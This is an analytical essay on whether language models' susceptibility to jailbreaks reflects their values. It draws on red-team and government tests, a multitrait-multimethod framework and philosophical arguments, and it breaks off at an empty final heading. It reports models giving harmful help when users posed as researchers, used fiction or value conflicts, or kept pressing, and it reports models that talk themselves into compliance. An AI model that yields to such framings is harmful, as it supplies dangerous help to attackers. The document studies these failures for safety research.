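# Jailbreak susceptibility and stated values in language models: one trait or two?

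## What is being compared, and what would make the two traits separate

Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train the underlying language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and in ordinary use they mostly do. When asked about its values, a current assistant will typically say that it would never help anyone build a bomb, and it will typically refuse a plain request for instructions. But the same assistant may comply if the person disguises the request or keeps pressing. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse.

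In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, saw this pattern in covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes how they used the assistants to create viable attack plans. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the tests set off safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours. The two assistants used for a plan involving an explosive device refused at first and then "eventually generated the requested information", according to GAO, as quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The investigators ran too few trials to show which of the four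 assistants is most prone to this pattern.

Resistance to jailbreaks might be part of a model's character, meaning the fairly stable dispositions that explain how it behaves across many situations. A model that gives way easily would then be less committed to harmlessness than its stated values suggest. Or resistance might be a separate property, about as closely tied to the model's values as the quality of a bank's locks is to the honesty of its staff. Deciding between these views requires measuring both resistance and values, and the result depends a good deal on which measurements one picks.

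### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. They then train it on conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests, and reward it for answers that human or automated raters judge to fit the company's policy. The same training also rewards following instructions. Kumari writes in *Explained*, a primer for the newspaper Business Standard, that attackers exploit the gap between these two lessons by wording harmful requests so that the model's tendency to comply outweighs its tendency to refuse.

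Jailbreak susceptibility is how readily a model gives way to adversarial inputs. Its opposite is adversarial robustness, which *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability to stay aligned and safe despite such inputs. No current system is fully robust. The UK government's AI Security Institute found "universal" jailbreaks (techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request) in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though experts now need more time to find them for some models.

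Refusal training is also only one layer of protection. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers add safeguards at deployment and monitor models afterwards, and it reports that sophisticated attackers still succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. Only some of these layers could plausibly be part of a model's character. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some topics to a less capable model. It offered the same underlying model to a small group of security organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably differ in how well they withstand certain attacks, and nobody would attribute that to a difference in values.

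Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which a given attack, with a given number of tries, obtains harmful help. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is measured. Researchers start with a list of harmful requests. The attack turns each one into a new prompt, the model responds, and a judge (a person or, more often, another model) decides whether the response counts as a success.

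The number of tries in that definition matters a great deal. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which rises quickly with *K*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests by a company that specialises in them, includes a public contest from November 2026 in which attackers broke the hardest of 24 models on 0.3% of attempts and the easiest on 11.4%. If the attempts were independent, fifty of them would break the hardest model about 14% of the time and the easiest almost always. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn as they go, but more attempts still make success more likely. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 chances to succeed on each request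 and the older one had only one.

They also put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, under settings that made its answers more varied, and took 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one response per request. So a model can look safe or unsafe on identical requests depending on how often someone asks. Some of the requests were also barely harmful, such as one about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and compliance with those is weak evidence about robustness.

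Judges introduce errors of their own. In a worked example from the same paper, two models actually comply with half of the jailbreak attempts, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Its mistakes are mostly false alarms for one model and mostly misses for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Any correlation between such rates and another measure would partly reflect the judge's pattern of errors.

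### Stated values, default safety and behavior under attack

Stated values are what a model says it values or would do, either in a questionnaire or when someone asks it directly. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked models' stated values by having them choose between two at a time from a set of 16, including privacy, care and truthfulness. They used five differently worded question templates, asking, for instance, which value is more important to uphold or which one the model acts on in practice. Other instruments resemble a personality test. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about known language model behaviors, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to each model 30 times, mostly as a statement to rate on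 a five-point scale. Both methods use self-report, which includes any answer a model gives about its own traits, values or likely behavior.

Default safety is how a model handles harmful requests that people state plainly, without trying to get around its training. Developers routinely report it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses to single harmful requests and describes it as high. Unlike a questionnaire score, this measures the model's behavior, but only in easy conditions.

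An attack success rate measures how a model behaves under attack. Another measure is how much it costs to break the model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks under identical conditions.

People often treat these measurements as one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them reduce to a pass-or-fail rate. They object that the language around such scores conflates resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. One measure can improve while another worsens. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is more robust to misuse than the previous Sonnet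 but slightly more susceptible to harmful standing instructions and to answers that someone else has begun for it. Calling that model "safer" would be fair, but it would hide the increased susceptibility that matters here.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose a researcher gives a set of models a value questionnaire, attacks them all, and finds that the two scores hardly correlate. This could be because endorsing harmlessness and withstanding attack are separate traits, or merely because they were measured in different ways. The questionnaire measured endorsement by asking the models about their values, while the attack measured robustness by observing their behavior, so the researcher can't tell which difference caused the low correlation.

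Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed this problem in psychology in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They observed that a test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Agreement that comes from a shared method rather than a shared trait is called method variance. To address it, they proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

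For the present question the traits would be endorsement of harmlessness and robustness, and the methods would be questionnaire and observed behavior. That makes four scores per model:

- For endorsement by questionnaire, the model rates statements about how much avoiding harm matters to it.
- For endorsement by observation, researchers count how often the model takes the harmless course in ordinary work with no attacker present. Default safety could serve here.
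- For robustness by questionnaire, the model predicts how often it would give way to disguised or insistent requests.
- For robustness by observation, researchers attack it and record how often it holds.

The numbers in both tables below are invented. Each entry is a correlation across a large set of models, and bold marks pairs that measure the same trait by different methods.

*Invented matrix A: two traits*

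| | Endorsement, asked | Robustness, asked | Endorsement, observed | Robustness, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement, asked | – | | | |
| Robustness, asked | .30 | – | | |
| Endorsement, observed | **.60** | .15 | – | |
| Robustness, observed | .10 | **.55** | .25 | – |

*Invented matrix B: one trait*

| | Endorsement, asked | Robustness, asked | Endorsement, observed | Robustness, observed |
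|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement, asked | – | | | |
| Robustness, asked | .65 | – | | |
| Endorsement, observed | **.60** | .60 | – | |
| Robustness, observed | .55 | **.55** | .60 | – |

The bold values are the same in both matrices. They show convergent validity, which is agreement between different ways of measuring the same trait, and they must be clearly above zero before the other comparisons matter. The matrices differ in their other values. In matrix A, a model's questionnaire score for endorsement correlates much more strongly with its observed endorsement (.60) than with its observed robustness (.10). The .60 also exceeds the .30 correlation between the two questionnaire scores, which share a method but not a trait. This is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that measures of supposedly different traits don't merely measure one thing. In matrix B, the bold values don't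 stand out from the rest. A model's endorsement score would predict its behavior under attack about as well as its robustness questionnaire score would, so there would be no reason to give the traits separate names.

Campbell and Fiske's further criterion is that the traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever method one uses. This criterion is meaningful only with three or more traits, since two traits yield only one correlation per method.

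A third possible outcome, which often occurs in real data, is that different measures of the same trait barely correlate, so the results support neither one trait nor two. Campbell and Fiske include an example from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty correlated at .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each child. Language models could produce a similar result, since Contreras found that their self-reports barely track how people rate their behavior.

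Researchers have already applied the matrix to language models, though not to this pair of traits. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used two personality questionnaires as its two methods. Both rely on self-report, so a model's tendency to describe itself in flattering terms would raise the agreement between them. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used a stricter test, measuring six facets of personality in simulated users by three methods, including scores for open-ended answers. The same-trait correlation was above zero in 99% of 360 tests. It exceeded the correlations that shared neither trait nor method in 79% of tests and those that shared only a method in 71%, and it passed all three checks in 68%. Convergence was easier to show than separateness, so a study that reports only convergence leaves out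 the evidence on whether the traits are separate.

As Campbell and Fiske point out, a matrix can show that a measure overlaps little with certain others, but it cannot show that a trait is distinct from every other trait. The line between trait and method also depends on what is being studied. A tendency to give agreeable answers is noise to someone measuring values, but it is what someone measuring agreeableness wants to detect. For this reason, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, would treat traits and methods as equal dimensions of the table. They also object that the original procedure compares raw correlations by eye, with no significance tests and no allowance for measurement error.

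### Noise and small numbers of models

Measurement error makes traits look more separate than they are. A measure's reliability is its agreement with itself when one repeats it, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how unreliability weakens, or attenuates, a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

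Contreras reports realistic reliabilities. For guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, the questionnaire had a reliability of .936 and the human ratings of behavior had .62. The square root of their product, about .76, is the multiplier, so a true correlation of .60 would appear as .46 and a perfect one would be expected to appear as about .76. For deference, the questionnaire had a reliability of .974 but the human ratings had only .31. This lowers the multiplier to .55, and the same true correlation of .60 would appear as .33.

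Attack success rates are also noisy. Beyer and colleagues calculate that with 75 successes on 150 requests, the true rate could lie anywhere from 42% to 58%. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 4 percentage points. If the true rates in a group of models also had a standard deviation of 4 points, half the variation in the measured rates would be noise, and the reliability would be about .5. This calculation includes only the noise from the choice of requests. Reasonable differences in technical set-up also moved the success rate of one attack on one model between 71% and 85%.

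Questionnaires vary more in quality. The scales that Contreras kept all reached .93 or better. Chiu and colleagues found less consistency when they reworded their questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored .55 and GPT-4o scored .63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over many items presumably explains much of the difference.

The number of language models worth testing is also limited, whereas studies of people can recruit thousands. With 25 models, a correlation must exceed about .40 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. In the examples above, a true correlation of .60 would probably be detected for guardedness (.46) but would probably be missed for deference (.33). Even .40 is marginal, and in the study by Contreras, the one correlation of that size between self-report and human ratings had a 95% interval from −.18 to .70. Models from one developer also tend to resemble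 each other, so 25 models may provide less information than 25 unrelated cases.

A failure to find a correlation is therefore weak evidence for two traits. If 25 models yielded a correlation of exactly zero, the confidence interval would extend to about .40 in either direction, and past .50 after correction for reliabilities like those for guardedness. Matrix A would also be hard to establish, because the gap between .60 and .25 would not be significant with 25 models under the standard test for two correlations that share a variable.

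Finally, if nearly every model in a sample refuses nearly every plain request, default safety varies too little to correlate strongly with anything. Campbell and Fiske consider it even worse when the range is narrow for one trait and wide for another. The newest assistants may be such a sample, since they refuse plain requests almost uniformly but their break rates differ by a factor of almost forty.

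### Three senses of "separate"

In one sense of the word, two traits are *separate across models* if knowing a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. This kind of separateness comes in degrees. For example, a true correlation of .50 means that the traits share a quarter of their variance. It also depends on who made the models. A developer that takes care over values may take care over security as well, and then both will improve together even if they have nothing else in common. The same applies to a general alignment factor, a single statistical dimension on which models that behave well in one test tend to behave well in others. Two traits can both follow such a factor and still be different traits, just as arm length and leg length are closely correlated across people even though arms and legs are different limbs.

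Traits are *separately changeable by training* if developers can change one without changing the other. Testing this requires starting from one model, changing one part of its training, and measuring both traits before and after. Comparing successive releases isn't enough, because too much changes between them. The traits may also be separable in only one direction. Training might strengthen a model's stated support for harmlessness without making it more robust, while everything that improved robustness also changed the model's self-descriptions. An engineer who wants a robust model and a philosopher who wants to know what robustness consists in would draw different lessons from that result.

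Traits are *separate in mechanism* if different processes inside the model produce them. Evidence for this comes from measuring the numerical activity inside a network as it answers, and from intervening on that activity. If a model under attack still represented a request as harmful while it complied, the attack would seem to have acted on a later step. Traits with separate mechanisms can still be highly correlated across models, as with the careful developer. Nor does a low correlation establish that the mechanisms are separate, since one mechanism, equally strong in every model, could produce both traits. The differences between models would then come from other causes, such as how much practice each had had with disguised requests.

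## The view that robustness is a security property, not part of character

People who defend language models against jailbreaks tend to talk like other security engineers. They speak of attackers, patches and bounties, and they judge a model by how much work it takes to break. This habit reflects a view that a successful jailbreak exposes an engineering flaw, not a flaw in the model's values. On this view, attacks succeed because of something other than a weak commitment to harmlessness, so someone who holds it can still accept that robustness and good values go together across models.

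The severity scale that Anthropic drafted in 2026 illustrates this attitude. It grades a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. It does not consider the model's values. In one worked example, a jailbreak leads a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when (by assumption) no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, although the model does the same thing in both cases. But a scale for sorting risks would probably ignore values even if they were the whole cause of susceptibility to jailbreaks, so the security view needs other support.

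### Fooling a system that has no values

The oldest argument comes from image recognition. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep neural networks are highly susceptible to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make the network answer wrongly. A classifier that labels a photograph "cat" may label it "lorry" after pixel changes that no person would notice.

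An attack can make a neural network classifier fail, but the classifier has no values, so its failure can't reveal bad ones. Language models are neural networks too, and they may well have the same weakness. If so, a successful attack on a language model is not by itself evidence that the model cares too little about harm. This argument is sound, but it shows only that networks can fail under attack for reasons unrelated to values, not that every jailbreak works that way.

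A further argument starts from how researchers define robustness. Schwinn and colleagues give the standard definition, which concerns the worst case:

δ\*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here x is the original input, f(x) is the model's output, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and d measures how much the output changes. Computing this maximum exactly is intractable in most practical cases, so researchers use successful attacks to establish a lower bound and mathematical certificates to establish an upper bound. Certificates hardly exist for large language models, so researchers have to rely on attacks. A model that withstands them may be robust, or the attacks may have been weak.

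Character has little to do with worst-case behavior. A person's honesty shows in how she acts on ordinary days and in the hard situations life happens to bring. It doesn't depend on how she would respond to the most corrupting sentence anyone could compose for her. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens. If it misbehaved on one in 10^50 of them, there would still be 10^50 bad prompts, and an attacker needs only one. Two models could therefore behave identically in every conversation they will ever have with ordinary users and still differ greatly in the worst case.

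Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them, as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports. His proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and doesn't give attackers a method for finding the prompt. If every model can be broken, then being breakable can't distinguish a model of good character from one of bad character. Models can still differ in the resources needed to break them, and Vassilev's practical aim is to make new exploits require more than attackers have.

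That point also limits the argument, because the appeal to the worst case gets weaker as the attack gets easier to carry out. An assistant that gives way when someone rephrases a request once has failed in a situation that ordinary users could easily create, rather than one found by searching through astronomically many inputs. Character is supposed to show in such ordinary situations.

Defenders of the view also compare models to people. Suppose someone drugs a nurse, who then gives a patient a fatal dose, or someone swaps the labels on two vials, and the nurse gives the same dose while trying to help. Nobody would call the nurse cruel in either case, but the excuses are different. The drug disables the nurse's judgment, while the swapped labels give the nurse a false belief but leave judgment and values intact.

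Some inputs may affect a model roughly as the drug affects the nurse, and tampering with the model itself is an even closer parallel. People who can download a model can strip out its safety training. The London organisation Tech Against Terrorism examined 13 such copies and all of them failed its test, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). It would be odd to hold that against the original model's character. Humans may even share a little of the classifiers' weakness. The online essay *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* cites evidence that people react to some of the attacks that work on groups of vision models. Robustness is no less important if it isn't part of character. The same essay warns that it might not matter whether advanced AI shares human values if attackers can still make it misbehave.

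### Taking robustness and alignment apart

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study alignment and robustness separately. They use "adversarial alignment" for an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when someone alters its input, and they argue that this concept combines two problems. Alignment concerns what a model should do, which people disagree about, while robustness is how stable its behavior is under attack.

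Copyright is the clearest example offered by proponents of this view. Some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. But some developers never trained their models to avoid it, and those models may copy text for anyone who asks directly. The benchmark then records a design choice as a weakness under attack. The same could happen with any value that a developer chose not to instil.

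They propose simpler tests. Researchers could tell a model to use slurs and have a program look for slurs in the answer, so no judge has to decide what counts as harmful. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger, and then measure how well an attack extracts the key. They would know in advance that an attack can succeed, because the trigger exists.

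The model with the key fits the security view well, because it can be more or less robust without having any attitude to harm. Robustness would then be a property a model has with respect to a rule, whatever the rule is. But Schwinn and colleagues' argument for the split is about measurement, not character. Two traits can be measured separately and still be correlated, as height and weight are.

One objection they list to their own proposal is that a benchmark made of slurs and keys would have missed the simple rewordings of harmful requests that were enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. People found these rewordings where automated attacks had not.

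The comparison with images has a related problem. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually keep the changes to the picture small, so the right label stays the same and any new label is a mistake. But a jailbreaker can write anything, including a story that would change what a reasonable person ought to do. Automated attacks are also much less dominant against language models, where human attackers do better, than against undefended image models, which they generally break completely. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of searching through text, which comes in discrete pieces. Another reason may be that many jailbreaks work through their meaning, which people are good at manipulating.

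Jacob Pfau's *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* separates cognition attacks, which exploit a model's particular circuitry, from other attacks. A capable model has many generally useful circuits, and an attacker who can choose among a vast number of inputs can find some that combine these circuits in pathological ways. His examples include algorithmically optimised strings of text and requests in an unusual encoding. Pfau adds that a capable human would have the same problem.

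Generalization attacks exploit gaps in a model's training. Developers train a model on a limited range of cases, which don't settle how it should behave in all the others. Pfau imagines a user who asks for dangerous instructions and says that someone will kill him if he doesn't get them. Training on sincere, everyday questions doesn't usually determine how the model should respond.

Pfau expects these weaknesses to respond to different remedies. More training data and exploration should steadily improve generalization, but their effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering a user's input should stop many cognition attacks, because it disturbs the exact form on which they depend, but he wouldn't expect it to help against generalization attacks. (A filter that reads the model's answer is another matter, since a dangerous answer looks much the same however the attacker obtained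 it.)

The security view describes cognition attacks. It fits generalization attacks less well, because part of what people usually mean by character is how an agent acts in situations its upbringing didn't cover.

### What expert attackers have found

The best public evidence on how models fare against skilled attackers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on research on more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, though AISI doesn't say how many it tried to jailbreak. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it attacked. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was almost as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

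Finding jailbreaks has become harder in at least some areas. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known vulnerability to jailbreak the older system. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a jailbreak that nobody had used before. This is one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show a forty-fold improvement across the industry.

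AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on the effort and resources that a company puts into them. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about .31). This gives little support to an idea that Xander Davies, who works on AISI's tests, recalls in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. People once thought smarter models might understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers.

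Robustness also varies within a single model. Davies describes one that took his team about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A thirty-fold gap is unlikely to come from a general disposition to avoid harm, but it is what we would expect if the company had strengthened the model's defenses on one subject. This inference isn't certain, because people are also firmer about some wrongs than others, and a model might be especially averse to helping with pandemics. But Davies, who would be in a position to know, attributes the gap to targeted investment.

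Results from 2026 are more mixed. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In June, according to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026), AISI and other testers failed to find one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 before their launch, after thousands of hours of attempts in all. In July, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's tests, which consisted of 1,500 attacks on each model, built from publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal attacks against Grok 4.5 and 249 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and a determined expert would go well beyond published techniques.

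### The contribution of external filters

Part of this progress came from safeguards outside the models. AISI credits real-time monitoring as well as safety training. Much of the monitoring consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous.

A better classifier can make a system more robust without changing the model's values. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a better classifier, which now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Attackers can trick classifiers too, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

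An attacker can also overcome a model's reluctance and still get nothing dangerous. When a researcher coaxed Fable 5 into continuing past its own refusals, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this didn't disable the company's strongest protections, because independent classifiers enforce them. A refusal may also have nothing to do with the model's reluctance. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's filters soon after the launch, which presumably isn't evidence that the model is deeply concerned about biological weapons.

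Filters don't account for all of a model's robustness, though. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it credited new training methods. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that FAR.AI failed to break. The two tests used different attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the layers around GPT-5.6 Sol probably provided much of its protection in FAR.AI's test.

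Safety filters complicate any comparison between robustness and stated values. A value questionnaire measures only the model, because its questions shouldn't trigger the filters, while an attack on a commercial assistant measures the model and its filters together. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell whether the model or the filters have improved. A low correlation between the two scores might therefore reflect how much different companies spend on filters. To learn whether robustness belongs to a model's character, researchers have to attack the model with its filters off.

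### When the attacker persuades

The main objection to the security view is that many jailbreaks give the model a reason to comply and don't seem to exploit a processing flaw. Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. Just under 2% of the answers were usable when the user claimed to be a terrorist who intended an atrocity, compared with 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher.

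These cases differ from the doctored photograph because the models interpreted the words correctly. They evidently had a rule against helping, since they refused the self-declared terrorist, but they relaxed it for someone who offered a credential that anybody could type. Measurements inside some models suggest that they detect the harm even as they comply. Adam Hadley, who founded the organisation, told The National that such a model has been made polite rather than safe.

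A defender of the security view can reply that these models are like the nurse with the swapped labels. The user lied, and the model could not check. Real researchers exist, and helping them is often right. Anthropic makes a similar point about the riskier kinds of cybersecurity work, where legitimate and harmful requests may be identical except for who is asking and with what authorisation. It plans to block such requests to Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be trustworthy. An identity check would solve that problem without improving the model's values.

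This reply works if a sensible person might believe the user's story and the story, if true, would make the help appropriate. A pharmacist who falls for an expertly forged prescription has done nothing wrong. But we would call him reckless if he gave opioids to anyone claiming to be a doctor, even though he was deceived each time, and recklessness about serious harm is a flaw of character.

The defender could use Pfau's distinction to say that a credulous model merely has a gap in its training. It does have one, but training also produced the model's honesty, its courtesy and whatever concern for people it shows. If those traits can belong to its character despite coming from training, so can a tendency to believe flimsy excuses.

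The security view explains some attacks much better than others. It is convincing for optimised strings and strange encodings, which have no persuasive content, and for attacks that get past a filter, since the filter was never part of the model's character. It is reasonably convincing for elaborate deceptions that would fool a careful person. It is weak when the attacker just appeals to sympathy, argues that the rule is silly or keeps asking, without garbling the input or saying anything false. People give in to that kind of pressure too, as Milgram's obedience experiments found, and hardly anyone attributes this to a fault in how they processed the instructions.

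## The view that values which give way under pressure are not fully held

Someone who praises honesty but lies whenever the truth would embarrass him doesn't value honesty very much. We learn this from the times when the truth is embarrassing, because otherwise he has no reason to lie. The same reasoning seems to apply to language models. A model has no reason not to endorse harmlessness in a questionnaire, and little reason to comply with a plain request for bomb instructions. An attack adds a reason to comply, such as a sad story, an argument or a user who keeps asking. If the model then stops refusing, its commitment to harmlessness was at most shallow.

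Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies a version of this standard to artificial systems, holding that a disposition that resembles a value should keep shaping what the system does when surface details change and when no approval or disapproval will follow. Zare reasons that good behavior in a test doesn't reveal its cause. A refusal might come from a stable grasp of why the help would be harmful, from a habit that certain words trigger, or from a strategy of behaving well during tests. These causes produce the same answers to ordinary requests and lead to different behavior only when conditions change.

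Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that we trust people when we can infer something from their conduct in one situation about their conduct in others. If a model is harmless only until someone rewords the request, we can infer little from its harmless responses about how it will behave elsewhere.

### Millière's argument from conflicting norms

The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), explains why the good behavior of models might be shallow in this way. He argues that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless produces separate dispositions, each activated by certain kinds of prompt, but no process for resolving conflicts between them.

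Such conflicts are easy to create. A full answer to a chemistry question may be helpful and honest but dangerous. An attacker can make refusing seem worse by presenting a harmful request as a kindness to someone in need, or make harmlessness seem irrelevant by placing the request in a fiction where the usual rules don't apply. The model then follows whichever disposition the wording activates most strongly. Millière recognises other kinds of attack, such as odd encodings, but he thinks attacks on conflicts between norms are the most effective and the hardest to stop. No general test separates a manipulative appeal from a sincere one, whereas a classifier can spot a meaningless string of text.

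People face conflicts of this kind too, and Millière uses a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross to explain how they cope. A *prima facie* duty carries some weight, but other duties can outweigh it. What one ought to do *all things considered* depends on weighing every duty that applies. Someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise should break it, even though the promise still carries some weight.

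Con artists exploit conflicts between duties by posing as a colleague with an emergency and asking for confidential files. This often works on people who are rushed, tired or frightened. But an employee with a few minutes to think can consider what would happen if she refused, and whether there is a safer way to help. According to Millière, models that answer directly have no equivalent step, so he expects them to be much easier to manipulate than people.

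He calls their alignment shallow for two reasons. Training makes dangerous abilities harder to reach but doesn't remove them, so a little further training can bring them back. It also teaches responses to particular kinds of prompt. A model that has learned not to explain how to build a bomb will probably refuse to explain how to build a missile. But it isn't prepared for a request that looks quite different, so developers patch one attack after another.

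Many of the stories attackers tell are absurd, but Millière argues that the models are not just naive, because other stories are plausible and the conflict would remain if they were true. For example, a student who really needed debating practice could still be asking for hate speech. Models can also say that a story is implausible when asked directly, so they have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it.

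Millière defines alignment in terms of behavior and takes no position on whether models have moral values. His argument supports the view in this section only if we add that a disposition isn't a fully held value unless the agent can weigh it against others. That addition is doubtful, because a father who gives sweets to a screaming child may have weighed nothing and still cares about the child's teeth.

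### Whether reasoning supplies the missing deliberation

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem to do what Millière found lacking. He tried several attacks on DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, and it still gave way. Sometimes its reasoning included a safety concern, but its answer did not reflect it. In other cases it refused in its answer, but the harmful material was in its reasoning, which the user could read. OpenAI's o1 resisted the most effective attacks on one benchmark better than the older GPT-4o did, but 28% of them still succeeded. In a public attack contest, o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

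Millière concludes that deliberation requires more than text that resembles it. A model would have to notice the conflict, judge how much each norm matters in that case, settle the conflict on principle, and act on the result. His examples show R1 failing at this, but they don't measure how often it fails, and the models are now old.

Later experiments support parts of his account. In *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added conflicts between values to harmful requests. On one benchmark, this raised the share of harmful answers from 4% to 49% for one open model and from 38% to 44% for another. However, the added text did more than state a conflict.

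Models can also use reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that models began to do this after further training on harmless mathematics or code. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defenses, though the user had not said so.

Millière places some hope in deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried a version of it by training six small models on the reasoning of other models. The small models picked up the style of reasoning but kept some unsafe behavior from before the training. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the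 requests that had obtained a harmful answer got a safe one more than half the time. It is hard to say whether such a model holds the value, just as it would be hard to say whether a person who turns down most bribes is honest.

Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each answer's internal representation with that of the model before training. Harmful answers tended to be closer to the earlier model's representation. Picking the least similar of the eight answers cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. This fits the idea that safety training adds a new disposition on top of an old one that can still determine how the model answers.

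Reasoning looks more helpful in an experiment by Ajayi and colleagues. They wrote 100 statements about outcomes in seven versions each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should choose the more desirable versions at least as often as the less desirable ones. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 54% and 74%. The test is strict, since a single dip counts as a failure. Reasoning made the models' preferences more coherent, which is part of what Millière wants from deliberation. But the experiment involved no attacks, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would keep those preferences coherent under attack.

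### Jailbreaks as evidence of inner misalignment

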